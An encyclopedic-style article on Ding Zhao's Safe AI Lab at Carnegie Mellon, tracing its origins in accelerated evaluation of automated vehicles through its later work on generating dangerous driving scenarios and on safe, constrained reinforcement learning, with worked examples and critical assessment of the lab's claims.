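# The CMU Safe AI Lab: the founding and history of Ding Zhao's group

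## How did Ding Zhao come to Carnegie Mellon, and how was the Safe AI Lab set up?

The Safe AI Lab is a research group at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. Its director, Ding Zhao, is an associate professor of mechanical engineering who came from the University of Michigan in fall 2018. The group develops methods for training and testing artificial intelligence in machines whose errors can injure people. It first worked on testing self-driving cars, then on systems that learn by trial and error, and later on robots and medical applications. It is separate from CoRe Safe AI, a CMU center for conceptual research on AI safety.

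### Vehicles, policies and rare failures

An automated vehicle does some or all of the driving itself. SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the vehicle can drive itself anywhere). In his doctoral dissertation, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016), Zhao used "automated vehicle" for levels 3 to 5, at which the vehicle steers, brakes and monitors the road.

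Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries an action, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself toward the actions that earn the most reward over time. The result is a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its action in each situation. A driving policy might use the positions and speeds of nearby cars to choose a steering angle and a braking force. Engineers don't write this rule by hand and can't establish that it is safe by reading it, so most of the evidence for its safety has to come from tests.

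Serious failures are hard to test for because they are rare. Suppose a vehicle has a fatal crash once every N miles on average. The chance that it drives 3N miles without one is about e⁻³, or 5%. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in N miles therefore need about 3N miles with no fatal crash. Drivers in the United States cover roughly 100 million miles per traffic death, so testers would need about 300 million miles to match that rate, and a substantial change to the software makes the miles already driven less reliable as evidence. Showing that the vehicle is somewhat safer than human drivers takes far more miles. In slides for a talk, *Test Autonomous Vehicles on the Publics Streets*, Zhao (2019) cited an estimate of 11 billion miles from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

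### Education and work at Michigan

Zhao earned his bachelor's degree at Jilin University in China. This comes from a single short biography, *Prof. Ding Zhao*, published by FISITA, the international federation of automotive engineering societies. He then spent five years in Ann Arbor and received a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the University of Michigan in 2016. His dissertation presented accelerated evaluation, a method that tests a vehicle in deliberately riskier simulated traffic and then corrects the result to real-world crash rates.

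Huei Peng, a professor of mechanical engineering, supervised the work and chaired the committee. Two other members brought expertise the work needed from outside mechanical engineering. Henry Lam worked in industrial and operations engineering, which includes the mathematics of simulating unlikely events. David LeBlanc was a research scientist at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), which had recorded millions of miles of everyday driving. The remaining members were Necmiye Ozay and Noel Perkins. In the acknowledgments, Zhao also thanked eight engineers at Ford for help and mentoring, and four collaborators at Denso, a Japanese car parts maker. Both companies were later among his partners in Pittsburgh.

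Zhao stayed at Michigan for about two years after his doctorate. He was affiliated with UMTRI when he released *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) with coauthors including Huang, Peng, Lam and LeBlanc. By May 2017 he was an assistant research scientist in the mechanical engineering department. That month, *From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng, 2017) presented his dissertation's method to the car industry. They published it through Mcity, which Peng directed. Mcity is a partnership between the university and outside companies that funds research, puts connected and automated vehicles on public roads, and runs a purpose-built test track. More than 65 companies belonged to it, including Hitachi, which carried the paper in its own journal.

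In *Advancing road-readiness testing of self-driving cars* (2017), the University of Michigan's announcement of the paper, Zhao compared testing ordinary cars to taking a patient's blood pressure, and testing automated vehicles to giving an IQ test. A crash sled measures what happens to a dummy in a collision, but testers of a driverless car have to measure how well it avoids collisions, which depends on everything else on the road. Mcity's *Development of Evaluation Approaches and the Certificate System for AVs* summarizes a project Zhao led with LeBlanc and Lam, which aimed to shorten safety tests from a few months to a few days without losing accuracy.

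### The move to Pittsburgh

Zhao joined CMU's Department of Mechanical Engineering as an assistant professor in fall 2018. Allen Robinson, the department's head, introduced him in the opening letter of Carnegie Mellon University's *MechE Magazine* (2018), along with Amir Barati Farimani, who worked on machine learning, and Eni Halilaj, who worked on biomechanics. All three used machine learning in their research, and the department was also building it into its courses. In its Winter 2020 issue, the magazine reported Robinson's view that artificial intelligence has its true impact only when someone translates it into the physical world, and that this is a mechanical engineer's job (Carnegie Mellon University, 2020). His view helps explain why the Safe AI Lab is in a department better known for engines and materials.

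No founding date or founding grant for the lab is on record. The earliest dated uses of its name are from August 2019. One is in the CMU Robotics Institute's *Designing autonomous vehicles to be safe in any conditions* (2019), a short notice about "Professor Ding Zhao and the Safe AI Lab". The other is in Zhao's slides, which are dated August 23 on the opening page. A profile in the Winter 2020 magazine describes Zhao as the lab's leader and puts his arrival in "last fall", so it was probably written in 2019 too. The lab therefore got its name during Zhao's first year at CMU. Barati Farimani and Halilaj each started a lab after arriving, and the Safe AI Lab most likely began the same way, as a new professor's group with no separate founding.

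The lab built on Zhao's earlier research. The research maps in his slides include papers from 2014 to 2017, all from his years at Michigan, alongside the newer work.

Zhao studied cars as part of a more general question, how to design safe robots that run on AI. He wrote that automated vehicles seemed "a perfect field to study this", and listed accidents that had already happened at leading companies: a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in March 2018, and an accident involving a Waymo vehicle two months later. "Safety is the ticket to enter the world," he told Carnegie Mellon University for the magazine profile, and without it AI "can go nowhere". He said companies around the world were spending $100 billion on autonomous vehicles, while no country had official rules for their safety. He argued that vehicles were the right machines for his research because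 people demand a great deal of safety from machines.

In the same profile, Zhao named two obstacles. The first is that failures are rare, which hampers learning as much as testing, because a system learns from examples and the most important ones are "in the corner of the gigantic data set". The second is that the driving task is hard to describe, since pedestrians jaywalk, drivers text or lose their tempers, and habits differ from place to place. Zhao's slides pair each obstacle with a line of research. Rare-event learning was meant to address the shortage of failures. Unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns in unlabeled data, was meant to divide recorded traffic into recurring situations. Doing that by hand was impractical; Zhao cited an industry estimate of 800 hours of work for one hour of video.

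### Organization and appointments

The lab is based in Mechanical Engineering, Zhao's home department, but its members come from more than one department. The CMU Robotics Institute's entry *CMU Safe AI Lab* lists it as a "collaborating lab", the institute's term for a group that includes institute members but is usually run by a faculty member from outside. Zhao is courtesy faculty at the institute. The lab's website also lists him as affiliated with the Computer Science Department, the CyLab Security and Privacy Institute, and the Wilton E. Scott Institute for Energy Innovation.

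Zhao was still an assistant professor in May 2021, when *NSF 2021 CAREER College of Engineering Awardees Named* (Brewer, 2021) reported his early-career award from the National Science Foundation. He was an associate professor by October 2024, when Carnegie Mellon University published *Safe AI for Safe Streets*. The exact date of the promotion is not on record, but it probably came in 2022 or later, because a FISITA biography described Zhao as an assistant professor while he was a visiting researcher at Google, and he later dated that visit to 2022 and 2023. He is now also a Dean's Early Career Fellow.

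Zhao gained wider notice in 2021, when MIT Technology Review put him on its list of innovators under 35 for China. The entry, *Ding Zhao* (2021), is mostly about his work at Michigan. It credits his postdoctoral research with the first unsupervised method for extracting driving scenarios from Safety Pilot, then the world's largest transportation dataset. It also traces part of the industry's testing protocol to his research at Mcity, but does not identify the protocol. It says his dissertation "was considered" the first statistically rigorous method for testing automated vehicles, but does not say by whom. The entry is therefore better evidence of Zhao's reputation in 2021 than of whether his methods were the first.

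### How the aims changed

The wording of the lab's stated purpose varies by source. In the 2019–2020 slides, Zhao promised AI that would be "verifiable, explainable, reliable, affordable, and good-for-all" in uncertain surroundings that may include people, and proposed to achieve this "by bridging statistics and cybernetics". The undated listing at the CMU Robotics Institute seems to date from the same early period because its wording is similar, though it omits "affordable" and replaces statistics and cybernetics with "fundamental learning theories and engineering technologies". Zhao's faculty page at the Robotics Institute lists robust, safe and generalizable as the first qualities, followed by explainable and verifiable.

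The current mission of the CMU Safe AI Lab is shorter: "Build Trustworthy AI Generalist for Critical Applications at Scale." A generalist, in this usage, is a system that can cope with surroundings it never met in training. The lab sorts its projects under four headings:

- the generalist itself;
- AI safety, which it defines as making decisions under critical constraints;
- "critical digital twins", where generative AI has to make up for insufficient data;
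- "physical AI" for transportation and healthcare.

The older statements were about properties that an outsider could check, as one would expect from a researcher who studied testing. The new mission omits "verifiable" and "explainable" and puts range and scale first. A mission statement is weak evidence of a group's daily work, but this one matches what its students work on.

### Teaching, members and alumni

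Zhao's first course on the subject at CMU was Self-Driving and AI Robotics, in spring 2020. The CMU Safe AI Lab now lists three courses. Trustworthy AI is part of the university's AI engineering curriculum and covers safe and generalizable systems. The lab calls it the most sought-after course in the program, but the lab is the only source for that claim. Modern Control for Robotics covers the older, model-based mathematics of controlling machines, including optimal, stochastic and adaptive control. Engineers, artists and social scientists from four CMU colleges teach AI for Humanities together, and its topics include film production and the evaluation of art made with AI.

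Zhao has also set himself a ten-year goal of producing 10 future professors, training 100 industry professionals through sponsored projects, and teaching 1,000 students in the classroom. On the lab's website, he describes his progress as "70% x 78% x 58.4% away from the goal". Taken literally, this means 7 professors, 78 professionals and 584 students remain, but he may mean that he has already reached those numbers. The figures are undated, and Zhao is their only source.

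The member list on the same site is also undated, and some of the people on it may have left. Besides Zhao, it has one postdoctoral researcher (Xingyu Liu), ten doctoral students and three master's students. The doctoral students' research interests include safe reinforcement learning, causal reasoning in large AI models, fairness, robots for acute care, and a "digital twin" of the human body or person, but none of them lists vehicles. The only member who names autonomous vehicles is a master's student, Azmat Hassan, though another, Yihan He, works on motion planning and predicting trajectories.

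Some of the lab's doctoral graduates went into academic research. Mengdi Xu has a post at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By 2024, Mansur Arief was a postdoctoral researcher in Mykel Kochenderfer's Intelligent Systems Laboratory at Stanford (University of Virginia Link Lab biography, *Mansur Arief*). His thesis under Zhao continued work on the lab's original problem. It combined machine learning with the theory of rare events to simulate dangerous situations that almost never occur.

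## How did the lab's first research make the testing of automated vehicles faster?

The lab's first research began at Michigan, with two problems that Zhao described in his dissertation. One is that crashes are rare, even non-fatal ones. In the United States in 2013, drivers covered about 530,000 miles for each crash reported to the police. A driver with average yearly mileage would have such a crash once every 38 years and a fatal one about once every 7,000 years. A road test long enough to measure these rates needs a large fleet and, by an estimate Zhao cited, costs at least $10 million.

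The other problem is that a manufacturer can tune a vehicle to pass tests it knows in advance. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates the safety of new cars, tested automatic emergency braking with the car ahead standing still, driving slowly, or braking at a constant rate. A vehicle could do well in all three tests and badly in other situations. Test designers also tend to choose such situations from records of crashes that human drivers caused, and automated vehicles may fail in other ways. Some engineers searched instead for the worst case a vehicle could meet, but that doesn't show how often the case occurs on the road. Zhao wanted a test that was nearly as short as the fixed ones but would still give a real-world crash rate.

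### The six steps

Accelerated evaluation works as follows:

1. Collect a large amount of naturalistic driving data, meaning recordings of ordinary people driving instrumented cars on public roads.
2. Extract the events in which another driver could endanger an automated vehicle, such as a car cutting in.
3. Fit a probability distribution, f, to what the human drivers do in those events.
4. Replace f with a skewed distribution, g, which makes dangerous behavior more common.
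5. Test the vehicle many times against random traffic that follows g.
6. "Skew back" the results to calculate how often the vehicle would crash in traffic that follows f.

Zhao's earliest version couldn't reliably do the last step. He removed the most common 99.5% of a lead driver's behavior, leaving only the unusual maneuvers. Two simulated human drivers then crashed about once every 7 miles, which he estimated was 58,500 times the real rate. The method could rank two vehicle designs, but it couldn't give the true crash rate of either. To get the true rates, he turned to importance sampling, a statistical technique already common in finance, insurance and telecommunications.

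### The mathematics

Let x stand for what the other driver does in one test, and let 1(crash) equal 1 if the vehicle crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability p is the average of 1(crash) over natural traffic:

p = E_f[1(crash)] = E_g[1(crash) × f(x)/g(x)]

E_f and E_g are averages over traffic that follows f and g, respectively. The two sides are equal because the second multiplies and divides by g, which changes nothing as long as g can produce every crash that f can. The ratio f/g is the weight given to each crash. If g makes a cut-in 1,000 times as likely as in natural traffic, a crash after that cut-in counts as one thousandth of a crash. To estimate p, the tester adds the weights of the runs that crashed and divides by the total number of runs.

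An invented example shows how much this can save. Suppose x is a standard normal variable (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and a "crash" happens whenever x exceeds 3.72. Then p is about 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, the number of runs needed to estimate p to within a fraction β is

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (1 − p)/p

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an error of at most 10%, n is about 3.8 million. Now let g be the same bell curve centered on 3.72. Half of the runs crash, and each crash gets a small weight: about 0.001 if x is 3.72, and about 0.00005 if x is 4.5. In the formula for n, the term (1 − p)/p gives way to

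E_g[1(crash) × (f/g)²]/p² − 1

which measures how unevenly the weights are spread. Here it is about 4.2, down from about 10,000, and n falls to about 1,600.

The best possible g would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the answer. Building this distribution requires already knowing p, but the tester can approximate it. The cross-entropy method takes a family of distributions that differ only in a few parameters and searches for the member closest to the ideal. The tester runs a batch of simulations, keeps the ones that crashed, weights them by f/g, and refits the parameters to them, then repeats this with the new distribution until the parameters settle. For the exponential distributions that Zhao used, the new mean is simply the weighted average of the values in the runs that crashed.

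A poorly chosen sampling distribution, g, can make testing slower than ordinary simulation. Zhao first tuned a distribution by hand to estimate crashes, then used it to estimate near misses. Ordinary simulation converged on an estimate of near misses after 5,900 runs, but the accelerated version still hadn't converged after 100,000. When the cross-entropy method was used to choose the distribution, the accelerated version converged after 364 runs.

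### Lane changes and car-following

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to human drivers who cut in front of an automated vehicle. The data came from the Safety Pilot project in Ann Arbor, where 98 sedans with cameras had recorded 403,581 lane changes. The researchers used the roughly 174,000 in which the car behind was closing the gap. They described each lane change by the speed of the car cutting in, the size of the gap, and the time the two cars would take to collide if neither changed speed.

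The researchers tested a simulated vehicle with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set following distance, and emergency braking modeled on a 2011 Volvo V60. They warned that their braking model might not represent the real system well. They estimated the rates of crashes, moderate-to-fatal injuries, and conflicts, in which the vehicle came within 30 feet of the other car. For each rate, they ran simulations until they were 80% confident that their estimate was within 20% of the true value.

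In the car-following study, Zhao and colleagues took 163,332 stretches of driving, each longer than 50 seconds, from 1.3 million miles of Safety Pilot data. The simulated vehicle had a simple controller that matched the speed of the car ahead and kept its distance. Testing is harder to speed up in this scenario because the lead driver keeps making choices. In the researchers' model, the lead driver's acceleration changed every 0.3 seconds, depending on the current speed and acceleration plus a random term.

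Making the random term more variable didn't work because the bursts of speeding up and braking mostly canceled out. After a million simulations, the estimated crash rate still hadn't settled. The researchers instead calculated the most likely sequence of accelerations that would end in a crash at a given moment. They shifted the random term toward that sequence and varied the moment from run to run. In many of the resulting crashes, the lead car sped up, the automated vehicle accelerated to catch up, and the lead car then braked hard. Neither the Euro NCAP tests nor the international standard tests of the time included this maneuver.

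| Scenario and event | Ordinary simulations | Accelerated simulations | Ratio | Published speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change: conflict | 5,900 | 364 | 16 | 2,770 |
| Lane change: crash | 6.13 million | 57,700 | 106 | 11,700 |
| Lane change: injury | 6.12 million | 36,300 | 169 | 18,600 |
| Car-following: conflict | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 | 328 |
| Car-following: crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 | 112,000 |
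| Car-following: injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 | 135,000 |

The published speed-up for car-following compares numbers of simulations, while the one for lane changes compares miles. A driver in Ann Arbor encountered a relevant lane change once every 7.64 miles. The researchers counted all of those miles for ordinary driving, but for the accelerated tests they counted only the short distance covered during each lane change. Much of the lane-change speed-up therefore comes from skipping the uneventful driving in between, which any simulation of lane changes would also do. Judging by the run counts in Zhao's dissertation, importance sampling itself reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 16 to 170. In both scenarios, the reduction was larger when the event was rarer.

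### The claims in the Mcity white paper

In their 2017 white paper for Mcity, Zhao and Peng generalized from these results, writing that the method could cut the testing needed by a factor of 300 to 100,000. By their estimate, 1,000 test miles would be equivalent to 300,000 to 100 million miles on the road. They also wrote that the method could save up to 99.9% of the time and cost of showing, with 80% confidence, that a vehicle is 90% safer than human drivers. A 99.9% reduction in the usual 11 billion miles would still leave 11 million miles to drive.

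The evidence was narrower than the claim. Each study simulated a modeled vehicle in a single scenario, and the factor of 100,000 came only from crashes and injuries in car-following. Mcity's announcement of the paper, *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017), cited 25.2 million miles of real-world driving, but the driver models in the two studies drew on only about 1.3 million. Zhao and Peng wrote that the method needed much more driving data. It also needed more scenarios, including left turns, oncoming cars, pedestrians, and snow or fog that interferes with sensors.

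The results also depend heavily on the model of human drivers. The researchers' accelerated estimates agreed with ordinary simulations, but both used the same driver model, so the agreement confirms the mathematics but not whether real drivers behave that way. When Zhao varied the randomness of the lead driver in the car-following model, the crash rate changed exponentially. A small error in describing drivers could therefore cause a large error in the result, and all of his drivers came from the Ann Arbor area. He also assumed that the vehicle's sensors worked perfectly and that people would treat an automated vehicle like any other car.

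Mcity kept part of the approach for its own track tests. Mcity (2020) recommended choosing test cases for highly automated vehicles from the statistics of naturalistic driving, if possible from the area where the vehicle would operate. Vehicles from different manufacturers could face different cases, as long as each got the same number at each level of difficulty. This makes it harder to tune a vehicle to the test, the second of Zhao's two problems. Mcity also published the original white paper, so its guidance isn't independent support for the method.

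### Finding the scenarios automatically

At CMU, Zhao's group worked on weak points in two of the six steps. One was extracting events from driving data. In the Michigan studies, the researchers had written the extraction rules by hand. For example, they counted a lane change only if both cars were moving at 2 to 40 meters per second and the gap between them was no more than 75 meters. Every new scenario would need its own rules. The group instead used software to break recorded driving into "traffic primitives", small building blocks that recur in the data, such as one car closing in on another. This applied the unsupervised learning that Zhao had proposed in his 2019 slides. Traffic primitives help testers decide which situations to simulate, but they don't give the probability of a crash in any of them.

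### Guarding against missed failures

The other weak point was the choice of g. In the car-following study, the researchers had used the equations of the vehicle's controller to find the most likely route to a crash. Manufacturers keep those equations secret, so an outside tester has to treat a real vehicle as a black box and search for its failures by trial and error, which may miss some.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, showed why this is dangerous. The CMU group wrote the paper with Henry Lam, who had moved to Columbia University, and it appeared at the AISTATS machine learning conference in 2021. The invented example above illustrates their argument. If a "crash" also happens when x falls below −3.72, the true probability doubles to about 2 in 10,000. But if g is still centered on 3.72, it will practically never produce a value below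 −3.72, and the estimate will stay at 1 in 10,000. The average is still correct in theory, because one of those missing samples would carry a weight of about a billion, but in practice the tester never sees one. The runs agree closely and the calculated error is small, so the tester has no sign that the estimate is half the true value.

When the mathematics of the system is known, the tester can solve this problem by finding the most likely failure in each separate region of failures, which the researchers call a dominating point, and building g as a mixture of bell curves centered on all of these points. The tester can then prove an "efficiency certificate", which means that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only with a power of the logarithm of 1/p, rather than in proportion to 1/p as in ordinary sampling. With a black box, the tester can't know whether the list of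 dominating points is complete.

Arief and colleagues addressed this by estimating an upper bound on p instead of p itself. In the first stage of their method, the tester runs some simulations, labels each one as safe or a failure, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The tester then adjusts the network's threshold until every scenario it classifies as safe is milder, in every respect, than one that proved safe in simulation. All other scenarios count as possible failures. In the second stage, an optimization program finds every dominating point of this enlarged failure region, and importance sampling estimates the region's probability.

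The enlarged region contains all the real failures, so its probability can't be lower than p. The resulting "relaxed" certificate limits the chance of a serious underestimate:

P(estimate < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ

Here ε is the shortfall the tester will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. If the neural network is poor, the bound becomes too pessimistic but remains valid.

In one experiment, the researchers used an artificial problem with two variables and two dominating points, for which they could compute the true answer. In one setting, the failure probability was about 4 in 10²⁴. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, the technique Zhao had used at Michigan, found only one of the two points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though its reported error was generally under 5%. The new method started from the same flawed samples, but its upper and lower bounds contained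 the true value every time. A cross-entropy search with two bell curves also did well, but a tester would have to know in advance that two were enough.

The guarantee assumes what the researchers call orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario at least as extreme in every respect must cause one too. Real driving can break this rule. For example, a driver ahead who brakes harder but also earlier may give the vehicle behind more time to react. The researchers also tested the method on a car-following simulation, which they described as only close to satisfying the assumption. To check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million, the method needed 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for ordinary simulation. Ordinary simulation produced no crashes in this experiment, so the researchers had no true crash rate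 to compare with the bounds. The vehicle was again a model, this time a standard formula from traffic research. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) continued the group's work by applying the same framework to intelligent driving algorithms.

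## Why did the lab turn to safe, robust and generalizable reinforcement learning, and what did it find?

Accelerated evaluation measured how often a vehicle would crash but did not prevent crashes. From 2020, the lab worked increasingly on preventing them by changing how a policy learns. This work grew out of its testing research, because a program that can find dangerous traffic situations for a test can also supply them for training.

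### Learning to produce dangerous traffic

In *Learning to Collide*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to cause collisions with a simulated car. Their program placed a cyclist near an intersection in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It chose the cyclist's starting point and direction, and how close the car had to come before the cyclist began to move. The program received more reward the closer the cyclist got to the car, and a bonus for a collision. It received a penalty for starting the cyclist almost on the car's route, which the researchers didn't consider a reasonable test.

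The program took the car's route and target speed into account, so it could adapt to a route it had never seen. After training on 10 routes, it was tested on four new ones, where it put cyclists in the blind spots that drivers tend to overlook when turning. It found dangerous placements more efficiently than an exhaustive search or hand-designed scenarios did. However, the car was easy to put in danger because it used a simple controller that followed a set path, and each scenario had only one other road user.

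Unlike accelerated evaluation, this method has no natural distribution f to correct back to, so its collision rate measures how good the program is at causing crashes, not how often the car would crash on the road. But it does produce hard cases. Ding and colleagues suggested training driving software against such a program to make it more robust, but left that for future work.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) worked with researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to build *SafeBench*, a common platform for this kind of testing. They wrote that importance sampling had "reached bottlenecks" with complex machine learning systems and could consistently underestimate their risk, a danger that Arief and colleagues had demonstrated. SafeBench covers eight types of situation that often precede crashes, taken from the US road safety regulator, with ten routes for each. Four programs,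 including the lab's own from *Learning to Collide*, generated 3,140 scenarios. The lab's program was the weakest, with 49% of its scenarios causing a collision, compared with 73% for the strongest.

The researchers then tested four driving policies in the scenarios and kept the 2,352 scenarios that made at least two of them crash. Each policy had been trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and only in ordinary traffic. An overall score combined ten measures, including collisions, red lights and smoothness. The policy with the best score in ordinary traffic (0.833) had the worst score in dangerous traffic (0.497). Another policy scored slightly lower in ordinary traffic (0.819) but did best in dangerous traffic (0.622). Scores in ordinary traffic were a poor guide to which policy would do best in dangerous traffic. The size of the drop in scores is less informative, because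 the researchers had chosen scenarios that made these same policies crash.

Other groups have since trained driving software on generated collisions. Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, reported that this training made planners more robust. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) describes a planner that improved in collision scenarios without getting worse at regular driving.

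### Three requirements for a policy

The lab set out its wider program in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey that divided the subject into robustness, safety and generalizability. A robust policy keeps working when a camera is noisy, a brake responds weakly or other drivers behave unexpectedly. A safe policy keeps the harm it causes below a limit. A generalizable policy copes with a city, season or type of weather absent from its training.

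A policy can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A car may keep a safe distance in every simulated test, then hit something because a sensor reports the wrong position. According to the survey, researchers had mostly studied the three requirements separately.

### Safety as a limit on cost

Safe reinforcement learning gives the system two separate signals, a reward for doing the task and a cost for doing something dangerous. Training then looks for the policy that solves

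maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step, T is the number of steps in a run, E is the average over many runs, and d is the highest average cost allowed.

Suppose a delivery car earns one point for every 100 meters it drives and incurs a cost of 1 each time it passes within a meter of a pedestrian. Its owner sets the limit d at 0.1, or an average of one close pass in ten trips. A fast policy earns 60 points per trip with an average cost of 0.4, and a cautious one earns 50 with an average cost of 0.08. The cautious policy is the better choice because the fast one exceeds the limit. If the owner instead subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each close pass, the choice would depend on the size of the penalty. The fast policy would score higher with a 20-point penalty, at 52 to 48.4, but the cautious one would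 score higher with a 100-point penalty.

The limit applies only to the average. A car that makes 99 trips without a close pass and then has ten on the next trip also averages 0.1, so it meets the limit. Xu and colleagues described two stricter versions of the problem, one that limits the cost in every state the system enters and another that applies the limit throughout training. Both are harder to solve and fewer researchers had studied them, so the survey mainly covered limits on average cost after training. The lab's main methods also use average cost, and the lab tested them in simulation, so the results can't guarantee safety on any particular trip in the real world.

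### Separating the choice of actions from the training

The usual way to solve the problem is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. The algorithm raises λ when the policy's cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. This is often unstable because the quantity the policy is learning to maximize keeps changing. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) proposed CVPO, which instead alternates between two steps.

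In one step, the algorithm works out how often the system should take each action, without yet changing the neural network. It takes situations from past experience, samples possible actions for each, and gives every action a new probability:

q(action) ∝ π(action) × exp[(Q_r − λQ_c)/η]

Here π is the action's probability under the current policy, and Q_r and Q_c are the expected future reward and cost after the action. The number η controls how far q can move from the current policy. The algorithm finds λ and η by solving a convex optimization problem, which standard software can do reliably. The resulting q is the best set of probabilities that keeps expected cost under the limit and stays close to the current policy.

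In an invented example, a car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and its current policy chooses each a third of the time. The expected rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and the expected costs are 0, 0.1 and 2. With λ = 2 and η = 1, the new probabilities are about 30%, 66% and 4%. Expected cost falls from 0.7 to about 0.15, while expected reward falls only from 2 to about 1.7.

In the other step, the algorithm trains the neural network to imitate these probabilities. This is supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and it tends to be more stable than training against a changing penalty. The algorithm also limits how much the network can change at once, so that one bad update doesn't ruin the policy.

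Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated tasks. In one, a car had to drive in a circle without leaving a safe zone. In the other four, a car or a simpler point-shaped robot had to reach targets while avoiding obstacles, which moved in two of the tasks. They compared CVPO with six other safe learning methods. Three of these could reuse old experience, as CVPO does, and CVPO kept to the cost limit better than they did while earning high rewards. The other three needed fresh trials after every update, and CVPO reached the same reward with 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations during training. Its reward was also comparable to that of a method that ignored the limit.

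After training, at least three quarters of CVPO's measured costs were below the limit. The researchers took this as evidence that it stayed within the limit in individual states, not just on average. That conclusion is too strong, since up to a quarter of the measurements could have been over the limit. CVPO also needs more computation than the usual approach, and it still has to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

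### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning avoids those mistakes by using only recorded data, but this makes the cost limit harder to enforce. An algorithm that overestimates every reward by the same amount still ranks the actions correctly. The same error in costs can make it misjudge whether a policy meets the limit, because the limit is a fixed number. If a policy's true cost is 12 and the algorithm estimates 9, it wrongly accepts the policy under a limit of 10. Most methods also fix the limit before training, so changing it requires retraining.

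*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as predicting the next item in a sequence. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. For each step of a recorded run, the transformer receives the situation, the action, and the reward and cost still to come. It learns which actions tend to go with a given combination of future reward and cost.

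After training, the user sets a target, such as a reward of 80 with a cost of at most 10. If the first action earns a reward of 2 and incurs a cost of 1, the target becomes a reward of 78 with a cost of at most 9, and the network chooses the next action based on the new target. A user who wants a more careful robot can ask for a lower cost without retraining it.

The user may request an impossible combination, such as a reward of 100 at a cost of 10 when no recorded run comes close. The network might then produce behavior that earns a high reward but exceeds the cost limit. To prevent this, the researchers added copies of the best safe runs to the data and labeled them with impossible requests, so the network learned to respond to such requests with the best safe behavior in the data.

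The researchers compared their method with six others on five simulated tasks, in which a car, a drone or a four-legged robot moved between boundaries or in a circle. In the table, a reward of 100 matches the best run in the data, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
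| Imitating only the safe runs | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Transformer with a cost request but no other changes | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.9 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 59.4 | 1.20 | 2 of 5 |
| COptiDICE | 50.7 | 2.96 | 2 of 5 |

Simple imitation of safe runs was safer than the specialized methods, and the lab's method earned more reward than imitation did. The relabeled runs were essential, because the average cost rose to 1.54 without them. When the researchers varied the requested cost, the actual cost followed it, but leveled off when they requested costs higher than any in the data.

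The data suited the method unusually well. Liu and colleagues had produced it by training another algorithm in simulation under a gradually loosened cost limit, so it ranged from careful to reckless behavior. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so a network trained on them would have less evidence of what to avoid. The method has nevertheless become a standard starting point. *CORMA* (2026), which handles several safety limits at once, treats it as the "traditional" approach.

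### Safe policies that fail when observations are slightly wrong

Both methods assume that the system observes its surroundings correctly. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when it doesn't. They altered the observations slightly without changing the real situation, as a faulty sensor would.

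They began with a mathematical argument. In many tasks, some unsafe policies, which the researchers called "tempting", earn more reward than the best safe one, as the fast delivery car did. When tempting policies exist, the best safe policy uses its whole cost allowance on average, because it could use any remaining allowance to earn more reward. A small disturbance can therefore push it over the limit.

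The researchers also calculated how much harm one altered observation can do:

extra expected cost ≤ 2Lε × [pC + γC/(1 − γ)]

Here ε is the largest disturbance, and L measures how sharply the policy's actions change when its observations do. C is the highest cost of a single step, and p is the highest chance of entering a dangerous state at the next step. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. An engineer can reduce the possible harm by making the policy respond more smoothly or by keeping it farther from dangerous states.

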